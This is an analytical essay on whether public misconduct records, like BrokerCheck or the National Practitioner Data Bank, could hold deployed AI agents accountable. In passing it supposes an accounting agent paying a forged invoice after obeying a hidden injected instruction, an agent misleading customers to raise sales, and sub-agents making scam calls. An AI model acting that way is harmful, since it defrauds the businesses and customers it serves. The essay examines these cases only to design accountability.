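# Public misconduct records as an accountability tool for deployed AI agents

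## What a public misconduct record is and what it could be attached to

A public misconduct record is a file of past wrongdoing or failures, tied to a named subject and open to people outside the body that keeps it. The subject may be a person, a company or a product. In the United States, an investor can look up a stockbroker's disciplinary history before hiring one, using BrokerCheck, a free website that the industry's own regulator runs. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, accounts or machines, rather than only producing text. A firm about to give one access to its bank accounts has no official equivalent of BrokerCheck to consult, but it can read the seller's documentation, run its own tests and ask around.

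Banks are no better placed, despite their experience of managing risk. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a draft whose lead author once headed the US regulator of national banks, reports that there is no published standard for stating, in a form anyone can test, what a deployed agent may do, how autonomously it may act, and what contains it. Customers, boards and examiners therefore depend on the bank's description of its own agent.

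### Registers that are easy to confuse with it

A list of approved products shows that each product passed some check before people used it. It doesn't show what happened afterwards unless the authority withdraws its approval. The Agent Reliability Profile that Hsu and colleagues propose is similar. It is a signed claim that a particular agent works reliably within stated limits, backed by the bank's own paperwork, in-house tests or an outside assessor. The profile must list open findings and exceptions, but it need not list past incidents, meaning events in which the system's use caused harm or nearly did.

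A model registry is an inventory of AI models. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that governments make developers (the organisations that train models) register their most capable models before release. Developers would enter each model's size, training data, computing power and test results, and check the entry twice a year. The government would keep much of this information confidential. The European Union has adopted a registration duty for some high-risk AI systems, but *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that its register shows which systems exist and who provides them, not how they behave in use. *AI Model Registries* compares its proposal with the US Food and Drug Administration, which keeps registers of medical devices and their makers, and a separate database of reports about devices that harmed patients. A misconduct record resembles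 that database, provided that outsiders can read it and that it names the product.

Confidential safety reports have the opposite gap, since they describe the failure in detail but don't identify who failed. American pilots can report their own mistakes to a NASA programme that removes identifying details before sharing the lessons. Pilots write frankly because they won't be identified, but for the same reason passengers can't use the reports to choose an airline.

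### Four ways a record can work

Deterrence is a reduction in misconduct that happens because the subject expects to be worse off if the misconduct is recorded. For example, a builder has a reason to finish a kitchen if they know the next customer would read that they had abandoned it.

Screening means that employers or buyers use the record to avoid a risky subject. For example, a school finds an applicant on a list of barred teachers and hires someone else. Screening does not make the applicant any safer to employ, and they may well find work at a school that does not check the list.

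Consumers can also use the record to choose between providers. A parent comparing two nurseries picks the one with fewer safety violations. That protects their child immediately, and if enough parents do the same, the other nursery loses fees until its owner fixes the problem.

The last use is to help regulators decide where to inspect. An inspector who can visit fifty factories out of a thousand this year starts with those that have the worst history. A file that only inspectors can open would be enough for this, though publishing it lets outsiders see whether the inspector visited those factories.

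*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) summarises economists' general account of why such records matter, which is that they let strangers cooperate because future trading partners can see bad behaviour and punish it. In that account, trading partners punish bad behaviour by screening out those who have a record of it, and the expectation of being screened out deters misconduct. With software, screening can easily work without deterrence. If its developer leaves a model unchanged, it will keep making the same mistake however many people read about it, but buyers who have read about it can still avoid the model.

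### Five conditions

None of this happens automatically. For a record to work in any of the four ways, five things have to be true:

1. Someone writes the entry. A victim, colleague, inspector or company has to notice the failure, have somewhere to report it and see some reason to bother.
2. The entry names the right subject. If it blames the software when the fault lay in the customer's settings, readers will avoid the wrong thing.
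3. Someone reads it, and does so before deciding.
4. The reader can act on it, which takes an alternative to switch to or the power to refuse or punish.
5. The subject cannot shed it, whether by expungement (the removal of an entry) or by an identity reset (starting again under a new name or identifier).

The same five questions apply to a stockbroker, a restaurant and a software agent, and if the answer to any of them is no, the record is usually useless.

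What a public misconduct record needs in order to work depends on how it is used. It can deter misconduct before anyone has opened it, but only if its subjects know about it and fear it. An employer who uses a record for screening needs other applicants to choose from. An inspector needs legal powers and has to recognise the same company under two names. Consumers perhaps have the hardest job, because they must compare subjects. To do that, they need both the number of incidents and the exposure, which is the amount of activity to divide that number by. An agent with 30 incidents in 3 million tasks has failed once per 100,000 tasks. An agent with 3 incidents in 30,000 tasks has failed once per 10,000, ten times as often, but looks far better on a list that shows only incidents. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a collection of publicly reported agent failures, lacks exposure data and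 warns against using it to rank vendors for that reason.

Friedman and Resnick point out in *The Social Costs of Cheap Pseudonyms* that anyone on the internet can easily shed a bad record by taking a new identity, and so misbehave without damage to their reputation. They argue that cooperation can survive if newcomers accept poor treatment from established players. Honest newcomers then suffer because of the dishonest ones. Applied to AI agents, this would mean that buyers distrust every new agent, including the good ones.

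It isn't clear that records should be permanent, either. Hadfield and Koh ask whether an agent that broke a contract, perhaps by accident, should stay on a blacklist for ever, and they cite theoretical work in which erasing records prevents buyers from concentrating on a few agents with long, favourable histories. They also cite a model in which players can manipulate their own records, and cooperation always collapses among long-lived players but sometimes survives among "medium-lived" ones. The fifth condition is therefore best read as forbidding the subject of a record to erase it at will, while still allowing a published rule under which old entries lapse.

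### Whose name goes on the entry

Suppose an accounting agent pays a forged invoice because the invoice contained a hidden instruction to the AI. An entry about this could name at least five different subjects.

A misconduct record could name the instance, which is one running copy of the system with its own user and history. This is precise, but the instance may have shut down before anyone noticed the misconduct. The record could instead name the model version, the particular release of the trained network that the agent runs on. If that version tends to obey hidden instructions, every agent built on it has the same weakness, and the warning is useful until the developer releases a replacement. A record that named the whole model family would still apply after the replacement, but it would blame new versions for faults the developer has fixed.

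A record could also be attached to an organisation, either the deployer or the developer. The deployer, which runs the agent for users, may be at fault for letting it pay any sum without a human's approval, in which case another deployer could use the same model safely. The developer is the most promising target for deterrence because it can retrain the model and could lose sales. But a popular developer will have a long record just because many people use its models, and readers will struggle to tell which entries concern the product they are considering.

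Hsu and colleagues use the deployment as their unit, which is narrower than a company or a model. It consists of the model and version, the surrounding software, the tools, the access rights, the operating environment and the accountable owner at a given time. They argue persuasively that an agent with read-only access in a test environment poses a different risk from the same product with access to live systems. But the Profile is short-lived, because a change to the model or the surrounding software that can alter tested behaviour ordinarily voids it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) contains a similar rule for agents' credentials, under which material changes to a model trigger a fresh attestation. Such a rule is sensible for a safety certificate, but applied to a misconduct record it would reset the agent's identity with every routine update,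 even if nobody intended that.

### Identifiers that link to past incidents

The best-developed proposal, *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), does not tie the record to a single subject. It suggests giving each instance an ID made up of an identifier and a set of attributes. The identifier is a unique string with one portion for the system and another for the instance. The attributes may include test results, certificates, the deployer's name or a link to a database of prior incidents.

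Their comparison is with the tail number of an aircraft. The number belongs to one particular aeroplane, and through it a regulator or an airline can find that aeroplane's incidents and maintenance history, as well as information about other aircraft of the same type. An AI system's ID could likewise lead to incidents at several levels of specificity:

- incidents of this instance
- incidents of instances that share some property, such as harmful instructions from whoever set them up
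- incidents associated with a particular user
- incidents involving one party or type of party and a system, such as hospitals using the version of GPT-4 dated 9 April 2024
- incidents of one version of a system
- incidents of several versions, such as every version of GPT-4

None of these levels gathers up a company's failures across all its products, though nothing in the design rules that out.

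Unlike an aircraft, which flies for decades, an AI instance may be short-lived and is easy to copy, so it is harder to attach a record to. Chan and colleagues recognise this and suggest that, for now, deployers link to incidents involving the system as a whole. They reserve instance-level histories for future agents that persist for longer. They also consider how IDs should work when instances multiply. A reloaded conversation keeps its ID. A fine-tuned system, one that has been trained further, gets a new system identifier with a link to the original. An agent that creates sub-agents passes on a link to itself, so that police investigating scam calls by the sub-agents can trace the agent that created them. A user can still avoid the link to an instance's history by copying the old conversation into a new instance by hand.

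Digital signatures can protect an ID against forgery but cannot ensure that its contents are true, and Chan and colleagues do not analyse whether an ID's attributes are accurate. This omission matters because, in their basic version, the link to the incident database is attached by the deployer, which has the most to lose from an entry. They also acknowledge that people may ignore IDs, as they ignore browser warnings, that owners may lend their IDs, and that agents that users run on their own machines may have none. They recommend limited trials, especially where agents move large sums or contact people, and would still let agents without IDs use services.

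Since 2024, developers have worked mostly on establishing who an agent is. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) lists as an open question whether agent IDs need a registry or a reviewing system. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) sets out a project at NIST, the US standards agency, on identifying agents inside companies, controlling their access and logging their actions. The project excludes external agents from untrusted sources, the agents whose history a stranger would most want to see. According to NIST's *Back to the Future*, many vendors are now building identity registries for agents, while comparable work for consumers is at an early stage. Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents* describes a draft specification that ties an agent to an internet domain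 name, so that others can check who registered it. ERC-8004, a blockchain standard, is closer to a conduct record because it includes a register for feedback on agents, but *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) concludes that the register's entries prove only that a record exists.

Even the work on identifying agents is unfinished. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, had the impression that engineers at a recent internet standards meeting did not always distinguish the identity of a piece of software from that of one running instance. Flanagan also worries that identifiers which let services recognise an agent everywhere would let them follow its user everywhere. This loss of privacy is a real drawback of making records hard to shed. Lawyers also have to decide what counts as one agent, and *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes compulsory registration for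 agents that take economically significant actions. None of these projects yet gives a buyer an official record of a named agent's misconduct.

### Prediction and causal effect

If someone built such a file, a finding that agents with bad records go on to fail more often would be useful, but it would not show that publishing the file had changed anything. The file's defenders would probably cite that finding.

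Suppose, as an invented example, that 50 of 1,000 advisers with a past misconduct entry offend in the following year (5%), compared with 90 of 9,000 with a clean record (1%). The record predicts misconduct well, and an employer or inspector could use it. But the fivefold gap could be just as wide if the record had been kept secret, because whatever made those advisers offend the first time may still be there. The gap is equally consistent with a public record that deters misconduct (without it, the 5% might have been 8%) and one that does harm by shutting people out of honest work.

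Comparing the same subjects before and after publication is only a little better. Misconduct may have been falling already, and subjects often enter the record after an unusually bad period and would have improved anyway. With AI, the developer also often repairs the model at about the time the incident becomes public, and might have made the repair without the publicity.

What researchers need is a comparison group. The cleanest method is to publish some records and withhold others at random. Where that is impossible, they can use the fact that one region begins publishing before another. If the offending rate falls from 5.0% to 4.0% where officials publish, and from 5.0% to 4.8% where they do not, the estimated effect is

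(4.0 − 5.0) − (4.8 − 5.0) = −0.8 percentage points.

This is a difference-in-differences estimate, and it is valid only if the two regions would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Researchers can also compare people on either side of a cut-off. If a regulator publishes only fines above a certain sum, people fined just above it should be much like people fined just below it, except for the publicity. Entries that expire on a fixed date allow a similar comparison.

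All of these designs can give misleading results if researchers miscount misconduct. When entries are public, subjects have more reason to contest complaints or settle them quietly, so recorded misconduct can fall even if actual misconduct doesn't. Good studies measure harm using another source, such as court files or insurance claims. They also follow the same subjects over time, because an industry's average can improve when its worst members leave, even if no one behaves better.

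Screening would be easy to test for AI agents. A researcher could show the incident file to a randomly chosen half of a group of purchasing managers and see whether they buy different agents from the other half. Deterrence would be much harder to test, because the people who would have to change their behaviour work for the developers and deployers, and there are only a handful of large developers to compare.

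## Financial advisers: BrokerCheck

On paper, BrokerCheck, which is run by the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), meets most of the conditions for a useful record. It names individuals and covers almost everyone who sells securities to the American public. Anyone can look up an adviser by name and see where they have worked, which exams they have passed, and what customers, employers and regulators have reported about them. Economists who used it to follow more than a million careers found that a bad record predicts misconduct well, and that many advisers with one keep working.

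### What BrokerCheck contains and who reads it

BrokerCheck shows the public part of a larger database. According to FINRA's *Expungement of Customer Dispute Information*, firms, advisers and regulators report to that database on standard forms, such as Form U5, which an employer files when an adviser leaves. After a customer complaint ends in a settlement or a ruling, the firm or broker concerned must report the outcome, usually within 30 days, and FINRA can punish them if they don't. Much of the record therefore consists of mandatory reports by firms about themselves and their own staff.

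FINRA sorts the entries into 23 types. Some record established wrongdoing, such as a criminal conviction or a regulator's final decision. Others concern a personal bankruptcy or a complaint that the firm rejected. Many are allegations that no independent party has checked. Honigsberg and Jacob (2021), in *Deleting misconduct*, point out that a customer's written complaint can appear without a third party verifying it, so BrokerCheck may contain a complaint against the wrong broker.

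Investors, brokerage firms and regulators all use the database. Firms consult it when they hire, and regulators use it to decide which firms to inspect, since they can't visit all of them every year. For public use, Honigsberg and Jacob cite an estimate of about 263,000 visitors in the 30 days before September 2018. On average, these visitors were older, richer and better educated than internet users overall. The estimate doesn't measure what share of clients look up an adviser before hiring one.

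Some advisers don't know about the record either. Honigsberg and Jacob telephoned 554 brokers to ask why more of them didn't try to clear their names. Only 19 agreed to talk, far too few to generalise from, but many of them had never heard of the procedure or didn't know that the public could see allegations. The publicity can't have deterred those who didn't know about it.

### How well a record predicts misconduct

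*The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2016) uses the BrokerCheck records of all advisers registered between 2005 and 2015, about 1.2 million people. It counts six of the 23 types of entry as misconduct: final criminal, civil and regulatory findings, customer disputes that ended in a settlement or award, and departures from a job after allegations. It excludes complaints that were pending, withdrawn or denied. A settlement is not an admission of guilt, so the measure probably includes some innocent people. But the median payment to customers was $40,000, which is a lot for a firm to spend to settle a baseless complaint.

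By this measure 7.28% of advisers had a misconduct record, and 0.60% acquired a new entry in any given year. Egan and colleagues then compared advisers at the same firm, in the same county and in the same year. Those with a past entry were 2.40 percentage points more likely to get a new one. Added to the average rate, that gives

(0.60 + 2.40) / 0.60 = 5,

which is the basis for the often-repeated finding that past offenders are five times as likely as the average adviser to offend.

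The paper's abstract puts the share of offenders who are repeat offenders at roughly a third, while its introduction puts it at about a quarter. The quarter is safer to use because the paper explains how Egan and colleagues counted it. Among currently registered advisers with a misconduct entry, 27% have two or more. If misconduct were random across advisers, about 2% would. (Offenders were observed for an average of 3.6 years after the first entry, and 1 − (1 − 0.006)^3.6 is 2.1%.) So bad luck and unreasonable customers can't explain most of the record.

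The risk of another misconduct entry falls slowly. In the year after an entry, 11% of advisers receive another. Some of those entries may concern the same matter, but the rate is still about 4% in the fifth year and 1.5% in the ninth, more than twice the average. A rule that deleted entries after five years would therefore discard useful information.

Even so, an investor who avoided every adviser with a record would not avoid most misconduct. If the 7.28% of advisers with records offend at five times the average rate, they account for roughly 36% of new cases, and advisers with previously clean records account for the rest.

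### Who hires advisers with a record

Employers do react to misconduct. Egan and colleagues compared what happened to advisers in the year after a misconduct entry with what happened to other advisers:

| | After a misconduct entry | No entry that year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Left their firm | 48% | 19% |
| Of those who left, joined another firm within a year | 44% | 52% |
| Left the industry (share of all advisers) | 27% | 9% |

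As the middle row shows, an adviser who loses a job after misconduct is nearly as likely to find another one in the industry as an adviser who left for some other reason. But compared with colleagues who left the same firm at the same time, advisers with recent misconduct went to firms that paid almost $15,000 a year less and employed about a quarter fewer advisers.

Advisers who changed firms after misconduct went to firms where more of the staff had misconduct records. Among large firms in 2015, the share of advisers with a record ranged from about one in 36 to almost one in five. Firms with more new misconduct were less likely to dismiss advisers for it and hired more people whom other firms had recently disciplined. Egan and colleagues call this "matching on misconduct". Because tolerant firms hire advisers whom strict firms dismiss, the industry as a whole punishes misconduct less than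 individual firms do.

Firms that tolerate misconduct can survive only if they keep attracting clients. Egan and colleagues suggest that many of these clients don't know the records exist or can't interpret them. Misconduct was more common at firms that served retail investors, and in counties with more retired people and fewer graduates, though Egan and colleagues call this evidence suggestive. If they are right, careful clients protect themselves by reading BrokerCheck, but the advisers they reject end up with clients who don't read it. Something similar could happen with AI agents if banks studied incident records while small businesses bought the cheapest agents.

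Egan and colleagues could see only people on FINRA's register, so the 27% who "left the industry" include some who stayed in finance. Honigsberg and Jacob looked up what happened to 1,515 randomly chosen brokers who had tried to remove an entry and had changed jobs at least once. After a failed attempt, 10% of the moves were to financial firms outside FINRA's system and 4% were to FINRA firms, in jobs that don't require registration. Honigsberg and Jacob couldn't trace another 29%. Some former brokers work purely as investment advisers, whom the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates instead of FINRA. One broker who had asked 39 times to have entries removed worked as an investment adviser until the SEC barred him from the industry. Honigsberg, Hu and Jackson (2022) also report that people move from the brokers' register to less closely watched licences. An adviser who moves in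 this way doesn't need to erase anything, because the new regulator and clients may never consult the old register.

### Whether BrokerCheck deters misconduct

Many repeat offenders are still at work, but that does not by itself show that the record deters nobody. Li, Peng and Zhang (2025) write in *When Spotlights Fade* that BrokerCheck "has been shown to be ineffective" in discouraging misconduct, citing Egan and colleagues.

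Egan and colleagues couldn't measure how many advisers behaved well because they feared a BrokerCheck entry. BrokerCheck covered the whole country throughout their study, so they had no comparison group of advisers outside the system. Their results do show that the record fails to stop some advisers.

The career figures make some deterrence plausible, because advisers often lose their jobs and part of their pay for misconduct. But it isn't clear how much of that punishment depends on the public record, because the adviser's firm usually knows what happened and might have dismissed them even if the record had been secret.

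A proper test needs advisers who differ in their records for reasons unrelated to their conduct. Expungement provides something close to that.

### What happens when an entry disappears

Brokers can ask an arbitrator to remove customer complaints and firm allegations from their BrokerCheck records, but not criminal, civil or regulatory findings. Honigsberg and Jacob found 6,660 such requests filed between 2007 and 2016, equivalent to about 12% of the customer and firm allegations made in that period. Arbitrators granted 84% of the requests they decided on the merits.

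Brokers whose public records showed no misconduct after an expungement were still riskier than average. Honigsberg and Jacob put these brokers' rate of new misconduct at 3.3 times the average, but this seems to be an arithmetic error. Their estimate is an increase of 2.3 percentage points on a baseline of 0.70%, and (2.3 + 0.70) / 0.70 is about 4.3. Either way, expungement removes information that clients could have used.

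That is a finding about prediction. To learn whether removing an entry changes behaviour, one can't simply compare brokers who won with brokers who lost, because arbitrators presumably side more often with the less guilty. In fact the winners went on to have slightly fewer years with misconduct than the losers. Honigsberg and Jacob got round this problem by using the lottery in FINRA's choice of arbitrators:

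1. A computer drew a random list of arbitrators, subject only to where they lived. In a case for a single arbitrator the list had ten names. Each side could strike out up to four and ranked the others.
2. For each person on the list, Honigsberg and Jacob calculated how often that arbitrator had granted expungement in other cases. Among arbitrators with at least five decisions, some had granted every request and some had granted none.
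3. They took the mean or the median of these rates across the list, then subtracted the average for the same region and year. The result measures how lucky the broker was in the draw. They used the original list because the strikes and rankings were not random.
4. They checked that luck made a difference. A list that was 10 percentage points more lenient raised the broker's chance of success by 9 to 14 points.
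5. They compared what lucky and unlucky brokers did afterwards, and scaled up the difference to allow for the fact that luck decided only some of the cases.

For example, suppose a lenient list raises the success rate by 10 percentage points, and brokers who draw a lenient list go on to have 0.03 more years with misconduct on average. Only one in ten of these brokers gets an expungement because of the list, so the estimated effect of each expungement is 0.03 / 0.10 = 0.3 more years with misconduct.

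The method assumes that the draw affects a broker's later conduct only through the arbitrators' decision, which is reasonable but impossible to prove. It also measures the effect only in borderline cases, where a different list would have changed the result, so it can't show what would happen if FINRA removed an obvious fraudster's entry.

Honigsberg and Jacob found that expungement led to 0.31 more years with misconduct when they used the median of the list. When they used the mean, the increase was only 0.04 years, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. This result is weak evidence because it depends so much on the choice of average.

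Honigsberg and Jacob found a steadier result for repeat expungements. Brokers who won a removal went on to have 0.16 to 0.20 more years in which they won another, and the effect was significant with both measures. Whether this counts as reoffending is debatable, because arbitrators are supposed to remove an allegation only if it is false, impossible or aimed at someone who wasn't involved. If they got it right, a second expungement means that a second customer made a false allegation. In the study, past winners applied more often and won more often, so some of them may have learned how to win.

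Expungement may also help brokers keep their jobs. Brokers who won expungement were 21 percentage points less likely to leave their firm when the effect was estimated using the mean of the list. The estimate using the median was about half as large and not statistically significant.

This study is also hard to use as evidence about public records, because expungement deletes the entry from the database that regulators and employers use as well as from the public website. FINRA recommends harsher penalties for repeat offenders, so expungement also gives a broker less to fear from the next offence. Honigsberg and Jacob were comparing a record with no record, rather than a public record with a private one. Their results would look much the same if brokers feared only FINRA and no clients used BrokerCheck.

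### The case for removing allegations

Brokers have good reasons to want a way to remove entries. FINRA publishes complaints before anyone has established that they are true, and a false one can drive away a broker's clients. Richard, an adviser who responded to FINRA's 2026 consultation on arbitration, describes a customer's complaint about an annuity. His firm investigated, found no misconduct and closed the case, though neither the firm nor the customer was a neutral judge. He objects that FINRA requires such complaints to be published regardless of merit.

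Employers can have their own motives for what they report about an adviser. *Advisor wins U5 expungement after accusing Ameriprise of defamation* (Shaw, 2026) describes an adviser who said Ameriprise turned against her after she raised concerns about "unethical practices". She won the removal of what the firm had reported about her on Form U5. If companies that run AI agents could write entries about the developers who supply the agents, they too would have reasons to shift blame onto those developers.

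The reason for the high success rate is harder to settle. Financial Planning's *Stricter FINRA rules lead to cliff-drop in advisor requests for expungement* reports that lawyers for investors see the rate as proof that arbitrators grant removal to almost anyone who asks, while lawyers for brokers say that only people with strong cases go to the trouble and expense. Most brokers who spoke to Honigsberg and Jacob put the cost at $25,000 to $50,000, which gives the second explanation some support. The higher risk among brokers who won removal doesn't prove that arbitrators were wrong, either. Honigsberg and Jacob imagine a scale of bad behaviour from 0 to 10 on which only scores above 5 count as misconduct. An arbitrator should clear a broker who scores 4, even though that broker is more likely to offend later than one who scores 0.

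Other figures support the investors' side, suggesting that many arbitrators heard only the broker's account of complaints that had some substance. Someone opposed only 28% of the successful expungement requests, compared with 75% of the unsuccessful ones. Most of the successful cases had ended in a settlement, so the customer had little reason to come back and argue. Honigsberg and Jacob could identify the amount paid in only about a quarter of cases, but the average among those was over $200,000 in every year.

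FINRA changed the procedure for removing entries in October 2023. The strictest new rules apply when a broker files a removal request against their own firm and the customer is not a party to the case. FINRA now picks three specially trained arbitrators at random, neither side can strike any of them, and all three must agree to remove the entry. The broker must apply within two years of the end of the customer's case or, if the complaint never became a case, within three years of when it was first reported. FINRA also notifies state regulators, who may attend the hearing.

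The early fall in requests did not last. Financial Planning counted only 15 in the first quarter of 2024, although some brokers had probably hurried to apply before the rules changed. FINRA received 144 requests of this kind in 2024 as a whole and 313 in 2025. Arbitrators removed 38 of the 62 entries they considered in 2024 (61%), 174 of 254 in 2025 (69%) and 46 of 61 in the first two months of 2026 (75%). These rates are lower than the earlier 84%, but that figure also covers other kinds of case, so the comparison is rough. Some brokers have also applied outside FINRA. One lawyer told Financial Planning that his firm was filing two or three requests in the courts or with other arbitration bodies for every one with FINRA.

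The new rules could also make Honigsberg and Jacob's study easier to repeat. The panel itself is now chosen at random, so researchers would not have to estimate luck from the list of candidates before the parties narrowed it down.

The rules on employers' reports may change next. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-06* asks for comments on further reforms to arbitration, and according to ThinkAdvisor's *FINRA Seeks to Revamp Controversial Arbitration Rules* (2026), these could include changes to the rules on defamation claims over Form U5. The threat of a lawsuit leads employers to write as little as possible about why an adviser left, but it also deters them from ruining a career out of spite.

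### What happens when local newspapers close

FINRA has treated low readership of BrokerCheck as a problem, and in 2015 it launched a national advertising campaign to tell investors about the site. Because the campaign ran everywhere, researchers can't compare regions with and without the advertisements. Local newspaper closures are more useful to them because they happened in different places at different times.

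A local paper might report that a nearby adviser had cheated clients, which the national press would rarely do, and it might tell readers how to check an adviser's background. Li and colleagues identified 247 local newspaper closures in 205 counties between 2011 and 2017. They followed about 950,000 advisers and used a difference-in-differences design, with advisers in counties without a closure as the comparison group. They also controlled for local economic conditions and for anything that affected a whole brokerage firm in a given year.

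After a closure, an adviser's annual chance of a new misconduct entry rose by 0.139 percentage points relative to advisers elsewhere, a 19.28% increase on the average chance of 0.721%. The two groups showed no sign of a difference in the two years before the closure.

The 19.28% estimate is probably too high, because newspapers tend to close in places with other troubles that may themselves encourage misconduct. When Li and colleagues compared the affected counties with economically similar ones within 75 miles, using a somewhat different statistical model, the increase fell to 7.74%. That is less than half the original estimate, though an effect of that size would still matter. With a 50-mile limit, the increase was slightly smaller and only marginally significant.

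It seems likely that advisers really did behave worse after the newspapers closed. All the data come from BrokerCheck, though, so an increase in entries could also mean that more people were reporting misconduct. Li and colleagues consider whether newspapers had been protecting advisers who bought advertising, so that customers noticed more after the papers closed. If so, customer complaints should account for most of the increase, but entries from employers, regulators and courts rose at least as much. The increase was also about the same near FINRA's offices, where detection is probably better, as it was far away.

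Advisers also faced weaker consequences for misconduct after a closure. Misconduct had raised an adviser's chance of leaving their firm by about 25 percentage points, and that effect shrank by roughly a quarter. The increase in misconduct was largest in counties with many older or minority residents and smallest in the best-educated counties, which fits Egan and colleagues' suggestion that misconduct persists where clients are least likely to check.

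BrokerCheck remained online throughout, but it did not replace the local paper. Publishing entries on a website therefore does not guarantee that they have their full effect. For AI agents, this would be a reason to care whether journalists, insurers or purchasing departments use an incident database, as well as how complete it is.

Li and colleagues didn't measure how often people looked at BrokerCheck, however, so the study doesn't show that people stopped using it. Newspapers may have been sending readers to the site, or advisers may have feared seeing their names in the paper, regardless of BrokerCheck. The study also doesn't show that BrokerCheck is useless without newspapers, since misconduct might have risen further without the site. Figures for BrokerCheck searches in each county, before and after its newspaper closed, would help to separate these explanations.

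## Doctors and police officers: records kept for employers

BrokerCheck can't help a client who never looks at it. American hospitals and police departments use records meant mainly for employers, which are more likely to be read because employers have a practical reason to check an applicant's past. Hospitals also have a legal duty to check. But employers often avoid creating entries about their own staff, and when an entry exists, the next employer or the regulator may read it and do nothing.

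### What the National Practitioner Data Bank contains

In the 1980s, a doctor who lost a post for incompetence could move to another state, where hospitals might know nothing about it. Congress responded in 1986 with a law that created the National Practitioner Data Bank (NPDB), a federal database that opened in September 1990. Three main kinds of event put a doctor in it:

- A hospital revokes or restricts the doctor's privileges (permission to treat patients there) for more than 30 days because of the doctor's competence or conduct. Doctors who give up their privileges during an investigation, or to avoid one, also get an entry.
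- A state licensing board disciplines the doctor.
- An insurer or other body pays money for the doctor's benefit to settle a malpractice claim or satisfy a court judgment.

The National Practitioner Data Bank's rules exclude matters unrelated to competence or conduct, such as a dispute over a doctor's fees or advertising. According to the statute, as reproduced on LSU Law Center's *National Practitioner Data Bank* page, nobody should presume that malpractice occurred because a payment was made to settle a claim.

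Hospitals must check the National Practitioner Data Bank when a doctor applies to work there and every two years afterwards, according to the database's *Hospitals* page. Licensing boards and some other health organisations may also search it, but patients can't. Levine and Wolfe, in *Hospitals Drop the Ball on Physician Oversight* (2009), a report for the consumer group Public Citizen, attribute patients' lack of access to resistance from the American Medical Association and other health care organisations. Researchers can download a version of the data with the names of doctors and hospitals removed.

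The NPDB received 3.8 million queries in 2007, and 14% of them turned up a report. Only a third of all queries were compulsory, and each cost $4.75, so many organisations evidently thought the information worth paying for. The federal agency that runs the database estimated from a survey that new information in its reports affected about 48,000 decisions a year on licences, hospital appointments and memberships. The estimate relies on users' accounts of their own decisions and doesn't show how many doctors they turned away.

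### How hospitals avoid making a report

Before the NPDB opened, the government expected hospitals to report about 5,000 disciplinary actions a year, and the American Medical Association expected 10,000. Up to 2007, hospitals reported an average of 650 a year, or one report per hospital every nine years. Levine and Wolfe found that 2,845 of 5,823 hospitals (49%) had never reported anyone. The share was still about 45% in 2023, according to federal figures relayed by Coronis Health (2023), a medical billing company.

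Some of these hospitals may have had nothing to report. If every hospital had been equally likely to make each of the 11,221 reports, about 15% would have made none by chance. The expected share would really be higher because small hospitals have fewer doctors to discipline. The states with the most non-reporting hospitals include rural ones such as South Dakota and Wyoming. The low numbers are suspicious but don't prove that hospitals broke the law.

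A survey of 144 rural hospitals in the Pacific Northwest, described by Levine and Wolfe, gives more direct evidence. Of these hospitals, 20% said they had made more use of measures that happened to avoid a report since the NPDB opened. The most common were monitoring doctors more closely (13%) and sending them for further training instead of restricting their privileges (12%). These may be good ways to protect patients. Greater use of suspensions shorter than 31 days, reported by 5%, is harder to defend, since a doctor suspended for 30 days can move to another hospital without the suspension appearing in the database. That 5% is only about seven hospitals, but others may have been reluctant to admit to the practice. A member of one state's medical board also told Levine and Wolfe that hospitals were giving doctors leaves of absence instead of suspensions and writing their bylaws to avoid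 reporting.

Any rule that AI developers must report incidents above a certain severity would give them a similar reason to classify incidents just below it.

Hospitals faced little risk of federal punishment for not reporting. The law protects them from damages when they discipline a doctor in good faith, and the government can withdraw that protection for three years from a hospital that persistently fails to report. By November 2008, 18 years after the database opened, the government had never withdrawn it from any hospital.

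Some states had penalties of their own. A University of Washington study found that, after adjusting for differences between hospitals, those in states with strong penalties were 40% more likely than those in states with none to have reported at least one action to the NPDB over five years. For a typical group of 100 urban hospitals, that meant about 11 extra reports. States that fine hospitals may be stricter in other ways, so the penalties may not explain the whole difference. Still, the result suggests that hospitals leave some reportable actions out of the database when they face no penalty for doing so.

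Penalties for failing to report don't help if the hospital never disciplines the doctor. At Redding Medical Center in California, two heart doctors performed unnecessary procedures on more than 600 patients between 1995 and 2002. One of them earned the hospital so much money that he could block its internal reviews. Inspectors noticed in 1999 that the hospital wasn't reviewing heart surgery properly, but the procedures continued until the FBI raided the hospital in 2002. The employer was in the best position to write the entry, but it was making money from the misconduct. A company whose AI agent increases sales by misleading customers would have the same conflict of interest.

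Public bodies also fail to report, even though they don't depend on a star surgeon's earnings. In a 2026 report on five veterans' health facilities, GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that the facilities had never begun deciding whether to report seven of their staff. Public Citizen found that the Department of Health and Human Services, whose own agency runs the NPDB, had left out of the database nearly two-thirds of the malpractice payments it made for its doctors and other professionals over more than two decades.

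### How the database changed malpractice settlements

Because a payment creates an entry, a doctor has a reason to fight a claim even when settling would be cheaper. *Impact of the National Practitioner Data Bank on Resolution of Malpractice Claims* (Waters, Studdert and colleagues) compared claims from before and after the database opened. Doctors and their insurers became less likely to settle, especially for sums under $50,000, perhaps because a permanent entry can hurt a doctor more than a small payment does.

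A before-and-after comparison can't rule out the effects of other changes in the law or the insurance market, but insurers gave the same explanation at the time. *The Elephant in the Room*, a guide from the insurer QBE, cites a 1994 survey in which 76% of malpractice insurers said the reporting rule had affected how they resolved claims. Among the larger insurers, 83% said doctors had become less willing to settle. Together, the survey and the study make it fairly likely that the database discouraged settlements. If so, some patients with small but valid claims probably had to sue or go without compensation.

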